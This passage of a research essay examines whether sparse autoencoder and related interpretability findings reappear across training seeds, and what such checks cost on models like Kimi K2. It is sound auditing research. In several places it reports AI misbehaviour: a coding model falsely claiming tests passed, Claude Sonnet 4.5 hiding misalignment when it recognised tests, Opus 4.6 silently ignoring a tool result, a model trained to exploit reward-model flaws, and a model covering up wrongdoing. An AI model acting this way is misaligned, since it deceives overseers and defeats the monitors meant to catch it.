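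Checking the auditors' feature on a small model might not work, because a small coding model may report passing tests it never ran after losing track of what it has done, while a larger one may do so despite keeping track. A stable feature for false reports in the small model would then be weak evidence about the large one. Small models are more useful for finding mistakes in the code and for choosing settings to try first on the large model.

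### Five seeds on one layer of Kimi K2

The table gives the size and likely bias of each saving.

| Saving | What it saves | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| One layer instead of 61 | 98% of training | None, for a claim about that layer |
| Comparing only the features in the claim | Nearly all labelling | None, if chosen beforehand |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | Up to 83% of training | None |
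| 16-bit weights and 8-bit averages with stochastic rounding | About 55% of memory and 30% of time | Probably small, but untested for matching |
| One SAE per group of layers | 43–54% on Pythia; nothing for one layer | Unclear |
| Fewer tokens | In proportion to the tokens cut | Features look less reproducible |
| A narrower dictionary | In proportion to the width, or more | The dictionary usually looks more reproducible, but rare features may be missing |
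| Text from one domain | Depends on how common the behaviour is there | Confuses the seed's effect with the text's |
| Starting from a trained dictionary | Over 99% in one experiment | Features look more reproducible |
| A smaller model | About 98% for Gemma 2 2B | Unknown for a particular finding |

The five-seed check on one layer of Kimi K2, with a million features and 3 billion tokens, already covers a single layer and shares one harvest among all the runs. It takes 480 H100-hours for the harvest and 760 for training. If the layer is halfway through the model, the harvest can stop there, which could save up to half of its compute without changing the activations. The other safe saving is to skip multiplications by zero. Assume that this makes training three times as fast, half of the theoretical best. At $3 an hour, the options are:

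| Tokens | Savings used | Harvest (hours) | Training (hours) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | None | 480 | 760 | $3,700 |
| 3 billion | Both | 240 | 253 | $1,500 |
| 8 billion | Both | 640 | 676 | $3,900 |
| 23 billion | Both | 1,840 | 1,942 | $11,300 |
| 23 billion | None | 3,680 | 5,827 | $28,500 |

With both savings, the runs could use nearly three times as much text for about the original price. That would be better than spending less, because 3 billion tokens is probably too few for a dictionary this wide. Cutting the text to 300 million tokens would reduce the original plan's cost to about $370, but a feature missing from one of those runs could easily have appeared with more training.

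The auditors can decide how long to train as they go. They could start by training all five SAEs on 3 billion tokens. If the original's feature has a match in each of the other four, they can stop there, having spent $1,500. If any of the four lacks a match, they can harvest more text and continue training all five, each from its last checkpoint, up to 23 billion tokens. They should decide beforehand when to check for matches and report the result of every check, because each extra check is another chance to find a match.

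## Can a finding be checked without retraining?

Training five SAEs on one layer of Kimi K2 costs about $1,500, even after every safe saving. Some cheaper checks need only the SAE a researcher already has, or the studied model itself. None of them measures quite the same thing as retraining with a new seed, so their value depends on which mistakes they catch.

### Predicting whether a feature would reappear

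Lim and colleagues looked for signs of stability within a single dictionary. For each feature in their Pythia 70M SAEs, they calculated six statistics on 1.31 million tokens kept out of training.

| Statistic | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | Average cosine similarity to the ten nearest features in the same SAE | 0.816 |
| Reconstruction contribution | Rise in squared error when the feature is set to zero, on tokens where it is active | 0.802 |
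| Mean activation | Average strength when active | 0.780 |
| Encoder norm | Length of the feature's encoder direction | 0.614 |
| Activation frequency | Share of tokens on which it is active | 0.610 |
| Encoder bias | Constant offset in the feature's measurement | 0.545 |
| All six together | | 0.869 |

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen stable feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. To combine the statistics, the researchers put them on a common scale and fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. They labeled features as stable or unstable using their comparison of three seeds.

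The result for crowding surprised the researchers, who had expected every run to find the isolated directions and runs to differ more in crowded regions. A feature in a crowded region might simply have more chances of a lucky match. To test this, they rotated the other run's dictionary at random, which keeps its crowded regions but destroys any real correspondence. No pair then reached a cosine of 0.7, and when they counted the closest pairs as matches instead, crowding predicted matches no better than chance. The activations of matched features were also most strongly correlated in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, at 0.95, compared with 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. The researchers suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts that every run represents with many features, but they haven't tested that.

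An AUROC of 0.869 is useful for ranking thousands of features but is weak evidence about any one of them. If the scores of stable and unstable features follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off with the same error rate for both groups misclassifies about 21% of each. About 76% of the features in the two groups were stable, so a feature above the cut-off would be stable 92% of the time, but a feature below it would be unstable only 54% of the time.

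Retraining once with a new seed separates the groups much better. If stable features reappear in 99% of runs and unstable ones in 2%, as assumed earlier for GPT-2, one new run would misclassify at most 2% of either group. Both calculations leave out the features in between. Lim and colleagues also excluded these features, roughly 15% of their dictionary, when they fitted and scored the classifier.

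### Would the prediction work on a frontier model?

The classifier transferred well to larger Pythia models. Fitted on Pythia 70M, it scored 0.846 on Pythia 160M and 0.819 on Pythia 410M, close to the 0.852 and 0.831 of classifiers fitted on those models' own features. On GPT-2, it scored 0.772 after the researchers recalculated the scale of each statistic for that model, but 0.414, which is worse than guessing, with the Pythia scales. Reconstruction contribution varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia 70M, so with the Pythia scales it outweighed the other five statistics.

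Rescaling needs no extra seeds, but it can make results worse. Lim and colleagues fitted the classifier on SAEs trained on 50 million tokens and applied it to SAEs trained on a billion. It scored 0.697 with the old scales and 0.630 with new ones. Researchers with a single SAE on a frontier model could not tell which scales to use, or whether the ranking was any good.

There are other reasons to doubt that the classifier would work in other settings. The largest model in the study has 410 million parameters. All the SAEs used TopK and came from the middle of their models, and the transfer tests kept 64 features active per token. With 256 active features on Pythia 70M, even a classifier fitted for that setting scored only 0.708. Every run also used the same text in the same order, so the classifier predicts only which features reappear when the starting weights change.

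Researchers could fit a new classifier on the frontier model itself. For one layer of Kimi K2, with a million features, getting the labels would require training runs with two extra seeds, which would take 304 H100-hours. If the classifier also worked on the other 60 layers, it could replace 120 runs that would take about 18,200 H100-hours and cost $55,000. Nobody has tested whether it transfers between layers.

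Calculating the statistics is cheap. A dictionary 128 times as wide as the one for Pythia 70M needs about 128 times as many tokens for each feature to activate as often, or 168 million. Running these through the SAE's encoder takes:

2 × 7,168 × 1,048,576 × 168 million ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs ≈ 1.4 H100-hours

This assumes that the activations are already on disk. The prediction also covers only features that the SAE has found, so auditors whose search found nothing can't use it to learn what another dictionary might contain.

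### Training tools that agree more

Another approach is to change the training so that any two runs are more alike. The simplest change is to penalize large weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, this penalty raised the overlap between seeds on Pythia 70M but removed about 90% of the features. By the strict count, the number of shared features grew only from at most about 330 (of 16,384) to about 600 (of 1,699). By the looser count, which compares only decoder directions, the share rose from just under 10% to about 50%, but the number of shared features fell from roughly 1,600 to 850.

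Someone could train an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features to find out how much of the gain comes from the smaller dictionary, but the researchers leave that comparison to future work. The starting point was also unusually poor. Lim and colleagues studied the same layer of the same model and, without any penalty, 64% of their features had a decoder match in both other runs. Some of that difference may come from their SAEs being half as wide, and some from differences in training.

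*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses a more restrictive design, in which every decoder direction must be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. If the only activations were (1, 0) and (0, 1), a decoder direction could be (0.5, 0.5) but not (−1, 1), which an ordinary SAE could learn. A relaxed version allows small departures from this rule.

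In tests on the image model DINOv2 with four seeds, paired features of ordinary TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. Archetypal SAEs were about as stable as older, slower methods of learning dictionaries, and the relaxed version reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs did. The gain may not carry over to language. Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text, so they left the method out of their comparison.

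In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) make each SAE learn its features in a set order. During training they cut off the list of features at many points, and the features before each cut-off have to reconstruct the activation without the rest. This pushes the most useful features to the front. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, do the same with only a few cut-offs.

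Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs with 4,096 features on Gemma 2 2B, using nine seeds. The feature order agreed well between seeds, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. But features paired across seeds were less similar than in Matryoshka SAEs when averaged over the whole dictionary. The ordered SAEs beat one of the two Matryoshka variants over roughly the first thousand features, but over only about the first 128 on Pythia 70M. A rare feature, such as one for false test reports, would probably come late in the order, where the method helps least. Training also takes more compute, and reconstruction was slightly worse.

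One of their results shows that starting from the same weights can make SAEs look misleadingly similar. When two ordered SAEs began with the same weights but trained on different text, their features had an average similarity of 0.8 and almost the same order. The researchers suspect that the later features had hardly changed during training.

Gerasimov and colleagues tried changing the loss instead, so that errors count for more in directions where activations vary little. This made features more stable but reconstruction much worse. Pooling features from several training runs avoided that trade-off in their experiments, but it still requires retraining.

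None of these designs can check a finding from an existing SAE, because each requires training a new one. They could reduce the compute needed to replicate future findings, provided the design doesn't force the runs to agree. If every run had to use the same list of random directions, every feature would reappear, so its reappearance would not be evidence for a finding.

Artificial data can show whether a constraint leads SAEs to the right features as well as to the same ones each time they are trained. In one test by Wang and colleagues, with 100 known features, the ordered SAEs' directions had an average similarity of 0.81 to the true ones, compared with 0.48 for TopK. In a second test, with 32 known features, the two designs did about equally well.

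### Intervening on the model

Interventions can show whether the model uses a feature at all, which the feature's reappearance after retraining can't. Ameisen and colleagues used interventions to test attribution graphs, which score how strongly each feature influences each later one. On 20 prompts, they removed every feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how much the activity of later features changed. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order.

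Some of that agreement comes from how the tests are set up. The researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another almost certain to match the graph. Knock-on effects are harder to predict. If the graph shows that feature A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A should also weaken C.

A graph's predictions become less accurate in layers further from the change being tested. In another test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the real model and in the version of it that the graph describes, then compared the results. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over the following layers. A long chain of steps in a graph therefore needs its own test, even if each link looks sound.

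The researchers also had a lot of freedom in the case studies. They usually changed several related features together, tried a range of layers and kept the one with the largest effect. To change the model's answer, they often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its normal strength. These choices make it easier to confirm an expected effect. For a stricter test, auditors could fix the layer and strength beforehand and compare the result with the effect of removing a random direction of the same size.

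Interventions take far less compute than training another cross-layer transcoder. Suppose researchers test 20 prompts, each with 20 tokens and 2,000 active features, and remove each feature in a separate pass. They would process 800,000 tokens, which would take about eight GPU-minutes at the speed of Goodfire's harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking. Many short passes are less efficient than one long harvest, but even at a hundredth of that speed the test would take 13 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 70,000 for training a second transcoder.

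An intervention can't show that a feature is the natural unit. In the earlier example of a plane for days of the week, removing any of the six directions found across the two runs would disturb the model's handling of days, so all six would pass. A failed test can also mislead, because other parts of the model may compensate for the missing feature. Intervention is the right test for a claim about what happens when a certain direction is removed, and retraining with a new seed adds little. Testing a claim that the model has a separate feature for false reports requires retraining with new seeds as well as intervening.

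### Training an SAE on a random network

An SAE can find orderly features even in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this to test the usual evidence for features. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers, and trained SAEs on the activations. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each SAE. To score a description, they gave Llama passages with some tokens marked and asked it to judge whether the marks fit the description.

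In many settings, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, though the gap was wider for the smallest model than for the largest. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. This helps explain why random networks otherwise scored so well. In an ordinary random network, the word "papers" always starts from the same vector, so its activations have something in common, and an SAE can learn an easily described feature for that word.

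Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how varied the tokens were that activated each feature. In trained models this variety increased from layer to layer, while in random ones most features stayed tied to one token or a few. The researchers conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs learn something from trained models, though they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from them. They recommend random networks as a routine comparison.

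Retraining with a new seed may reveal some features that look meaningful only because they have a tidy description. In the random GPT-2 that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, the share of features that were stable across seeds collapsed at a wide range of matching thresholds, though this evidence comes from one small model.

A stable feature can still be trivial. Some of the stable features in the trained GPT-2 respond mainly to a single word, such as "lock" or "firm", and may reflect little more than that word's presence in the text. Researchers can spot these features by measuring the variety of tokens each one responds to. This takes almost no extra work because it uses the same passages they collect to write the descriptions.

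A random-network control takes more compute than training with another seed because it can't reuse the stored activations. For one layer of Kimi K2, the control would need a new harvest and a training run, which together would take 632 H100-hours, compared with 152 for another seed. But researchers need only one control for all the findings from that layer.

### Errors that every seed repeats

The table compares these checks for Kimi K2, using one layer, a million features and 3 billion training tokens.

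| Check | H100-hours | Can catch | Can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extra seed | 152 | A feature that depends on the starting weights | An error that all runs share |
| Prediction from one run | 1.4, plus 304 once for labels | Features that are likely to disappear | Features that the SAE never found |
| Two runs of a more stable design | 304 or more | Instability in new findings | Agreement that the design forces |
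| Interventions, 800,000 tokens | 0.1 to 13 | A direction that the model doesn't use | An arbitrary choice among equally good directions |
| An SAE on a random network | 632 | A feature that comes from the text alone | Dependence on the seed |

Cross-layer transcoders trained from different seeds can all make the same error of skipping a step that the model performs. Ameisen and colleagues give an example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which their 18-layer model should complete with "Denmark". Transcoders that cover one layer each show a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaces the chain with features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the computation if the model builds up the signal over several layers. Intervening in the middle layers could reveal the error, because the graph implies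 that removing the Copenhagen signal there should make little difference.

Other errors come from the data, and these can survive interventions as well. Suppose the coding model always writes "all tests passed" when it makes a false report, and the auditors' feature responds only to that phrase. Every new SAE is likely to have a feature for such a common phrase. Removing the feature may also reduce false reports, because the model stops writing the phrase it uses to make them. The finding would then pass both tests even if the model had no representation of falsehood.

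An SAE trained on a version of the model with random weights might expose the mistake if one of its features flagged the same transcripts. The auditors can test this more directly, and with much less compute, by collecting a few hundred transcripts in which the model ran the tests, the tests passed, and the model reported this in the same words as in the false reports. If the feature activates as often on these honest reports as on the false ones, it detects the phrase.

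## What do laboratories replicate now, and should they do more?

Google DeepMind used more than one seed to train a few of the tools in Gemma Scope 2, its collection for the Gemma 3 models. Most of the large tools that other laboratories have described each seem to come from a single training run. Whether laboratories should replicate more depends on what they conclude from the tools and whether the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

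### The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2

One part of the collection covers every layer of each model with a few settings. Another covers only four layers, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model, with more settings. In the four-layer part, SAEs for the residual stream come in 12 combinations of four widths and three sparsity levels. McDougall and colleagues trained extra seeds for only one of these. They did the same for the four-layer transcoders, the CLTs, and crosscoders, which describe the residual stream at all four layers with a single set of features. The technical paper doesn't give the number of extra seeds or the combination they use.

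One extra seed at one combination adds at most 20 tools, or about 2%, to the collection's roughly 870 single-layer tools for the 4-billion-parameter model (20 for each of 34 layers, plus 192 in the four-layer part).

Researchers could still use the extra seeds to test whether features become less stable as models grow, a question that earlier studies left open. The collection covers five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. If DeepMind repeated the same combination for each size, anyone could download the SAEs and compare them at a fixed width without training anything. No one appears to have published this comparison.

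The extra seeds repeat only one combination of width and sparsity, so they can't show how stability changes with either, and they don't help much in checking individual findings. A researcher who finds a feature at one of the other 11 combinations can look for it in the repeated one, but if it's missing, the difference in width or sparsity could be the reason. The gap is worst for circuits, because Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends building attribution graphs with the single-layer transcoders that cover every layer, and none of those has a second seed.

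The collection also contains pairs of SAEs that could be mistaken for replications. McDougall and colleagues made the SAEs for the chat versions of the models by training the base versions' SAEs further on conversations. Because each chat SAE started from a trained one, a feature that appears in both is little evidence that an independent run would find it.

### Single runs elsewhere

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI describe one SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. Anthropic's three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had different widths, so comparing them mixes the effects of seed and size. Goodfire trained one SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking and mentions no second run. Its main result, that turning features up or down changes the model's reasoning as it is being written, doesn't require another seed.

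*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, an early attempt to reproduce Anthropic's results, already compared autoencoders trained with different seeds. More than half of the features hardly ever activated, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction. The direction appeared again with other seeds, which the paper interprets as a sign that it belongs to the model and not to the autoencoder. But an autoencoder trained to avoid that direction formed a similar cluster along a new one. The training method itself may therefore produce such clusters, in which case every seed would repeat the error.

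### Features in system cards

A system card describes the tests a developer ran on a new model. Anthropic's cards now include evidence from inside the model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. Anthropic used SAE features and attribution graphs in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, has about 30 pages on the model's internals, including cases in which the model acted too aggressively or covered up wrongdoing.

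Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers find transcripts of worrying behaviour, identify important features active in them, and use those features to monitor other transcripts or to build attribution graphs.

*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, using a version of the model from partway through its later training. *Section 4b* of the same summary reports that Anthropic used features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) to monitor samples of training transcripts. It is unclear from these descriptions whether Anthropic repeated any finding with another SAE.

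Replication matters more when a monitor flags nothing than when it flags a transcript. Someone can read a flagged transcript to see whether the model did anything wrong. But a monitor that flags nothing may lack the right feature, which a second dictionary might contain.

The evidence from features was also only one part of the assessment. Anthropic decided against general release largely because capability tests showed that the model could find and exploit security flaws. An error in one SAE would probably not have changed that decision.

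### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic has also started using a tool that produces text instead of a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two copies of a language model trained together. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate. The reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

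For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 H100-hours, which costs about $1,700 at $3 an hour. This excludes an earlier stage in which both copies learn from summaries written by another model. The main stage alone is nearly four times the estimate for an extra million-feature SAE on one layer of Kimi K2.

The researchers mostly checked their findings with other methods. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. Finding the cause in the data is much better evidence than getting the same description from a second NLA.

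In a case similar to the false test reports, the researchers rigged a code-running tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph built from SAE features supported this account. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement rules out some errors that two NLAs might share.

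Retraining at another layer changed one finding. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. An NLA trained on a layer near the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned reward models, and automated auditors used these to find the cause of the behaviour. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned the individual flaws but not reward models. Mentions of reward models also jumped about halfway through the NLA's training and then fell, which the researchers can't explain. Someone who used only the later layer, or stopped training when there were few mentions, could have missed the cause.

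The results on evaluation awareness are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They applied the NLA to 50 randomly chosen tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned being tested. The share of transcripts counted was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. The rates moved in the expected direction when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model. But nobody can observe what the model believed, and the researchers warn against reading the percentages as absolute. Training a second NLA would at least show how much the percentages depend on the training run. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

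### The case for making consistency a priority

Song and colleagues want researchers to report how well independent runs agree as routinely as they report reconstruction error. They argue, among other things, that if features recur, researchers can avoid wasted work by carrying labels over from one SAE to the next. This could save far more money than training costs. By the earlier estimates, training an extra million-feature SAE for Kimi K2 costs $456, while labelling its features and scoring the labels with GPT-5.6 Terra would cost $79,000.

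But a feature's label carries over to another SAE only when the two features match closely. Song and colleagues paired the features of two SAEs and had a language model rate the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

Against the view that consistency is out of reach, they point to their score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. To get it, they tried a range of settings and kept those that gave the best agreement across three runs. It therefore shows what a careful search can achieve on a small model, not what a typical SAE does. The average also hides large differences between common and rare features:

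| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Features for rare misbehaviour would probably be in the first row. If none of those 127 features had a counterpart in the other run, the overall average would fall by only about 0.004. Song and colleagues therefore suggest grouping features by how often they activate and reporting a score for each group, which is a better guide than one score for the whole dictionary.

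The agreement score between two runs doesn't settle whether the features are right. In one of their tests on artificial data, the SAEs had 160 features but the data had only 80 true ones. The SAEs' directions matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, yet two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because each had spare features and used them differently. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* ran another test on artificial data, in which three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Two runs that found the same 8% would agree very well despite missing most of the true features.

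If laboratories competed on consistency, the easiest way to improve might be to train smaller dictionaries. That would remove many of the rare features that auditors need.

Song and colleagues accept that exploratory work can rely on a single run, but they ask researchers to measure stability when a claim is meant to support something like safety verification. This demand is more modest and easier to defend than making consistency a goal for every SAE.

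### The case for judging tools by results

Another view is that a dictionary is one useful way among several of breaking up an activation, so researchers should ask what it lets them do. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with tricks that the detector hadn't seen in training. The team moved away from basic research on SAEs after this test.

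A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, was nearly perfect. A detector that used one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new tricks, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team trained chat SAEs in several ways, including from scratch, and all did about equally well, so the failure is unlikely to come from one unlucky run.

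The SAEs did help the team notice that harmful and harmless examples had different formatting, which a detector could have used to tell them apart. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could spot such problems about as well.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turns this into a general policy of starting with the simplest method and measuring progress on concrete tasks. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misalignment in tests because it often recognised them as tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

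These simple methods also avoid much of the replication problem. Computing the difference between a model's activations on two prompts involves no training, so it has no random seed. A standard linear probe has one best solution, so its starting weights barely matter. Both methods depend on the researcher's choice of examples, but varying the examples takes little compute.

But a researcher can train a probe only for something they already have in mind. DeepMind still considers SAEs powerful for discovering the unexpected, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs work best for this. If so, differences between runs matter more than DeepMind's change of direction might suggest. Retraining with a new seed is a poor way to improve a detector that already works, but a missing feature does the most harm in discovery, because nobody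 knows to look for it.

Changing the tool may reveal more than changing the seed. In *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic describes SAEs trained on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. In one conversation, an AI assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. Researchers studied the conversation with an ordinary SAE and a turn-averaged SAE, both trained on Qwen 2.5 7B. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about numbers and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Another seed of the ordinary SAE would probably have produced more features about arithmetic.

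Concrete tasks can mislead too. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports DeepMind's approach but objects that DeepMind doesn't explain how researchers would notice when a task no longer tracks what they care about. In the coding example, a detector for the phrase "all tests passed" could do well on a benchmark yet miss every false report that is worded differently.

### Is a second run worth the effort?

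Compute is a weak excuse for not repeating a finding from one layer. Training a second SAE on a model like Kimi K2 would take an estimated 152 H100-hours, or 19 hours on a machine with eight H100s. Anthropic made the first version of Claude Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026 and published the card six weeks later, so it probably had time to train several. It would have had less time before the internal launch, which followed a 24-hour alignment review, unless the SAEs were ready in advance.

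The time of people who can interpret the results is probably the scarcer resource. Someone has to read the passages that activate each possible match and decide whether a failure to match matters. They could also spend those hours training a probe, testing an intervention or searching the training data, as in the case of the Russian answers. Where such a check is possible, it is usually better than retraining with another seed.

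Laboratories should therefore do more replication, but not for every feature they cite. The case for it is strongest when nobody can check a conclusion against the model's behaviour or training data, as with claims that a search of the model's internals found nothing worrying, or estimates of what a model believes but doesn't say. If a report doesn't disclose that such a conclusion rests on a single training run of the tool, the evidence looks stronger than it is.

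### What outsiders can check

For open models, outsiders can do the replication. Anyone with a few thousand dollars could repeat Goodfire's harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking and train several SAEs on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and NLAs for open models, so another group could measure how much NLAs vary.

Outsiders can't train their own SAEs on closed models. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. But training an SAE requires billions of activations, which a model's answers don't reveal. Song and colleagues raise a similar problem for SAEs trained on private data. They argue that when outsiders can't inspect the data, agreement between runs makes an SAE's features more credible.

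A laboratory could report that agreement without giving away much, by publishing how many new runs contained a match for each cited feature and how similar the matches were. Those figures would not reveal the width of the model's activations, as publishing a dictionary would. OpenAI has never disclosed that width for GPT-4. Where only one run exists, statistics like those Lim and colleagues used could give a rough prediction, although no one has tested them on a frontier model.

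Readers would still have to trust the laboratory's numbers. An outside auditor could check them by choosing the features and the matching rule before the laboratory trains the new SAEs on its own computers. The activations would stay inside the laboratory, and the laboratory couldn't pick which features to report.
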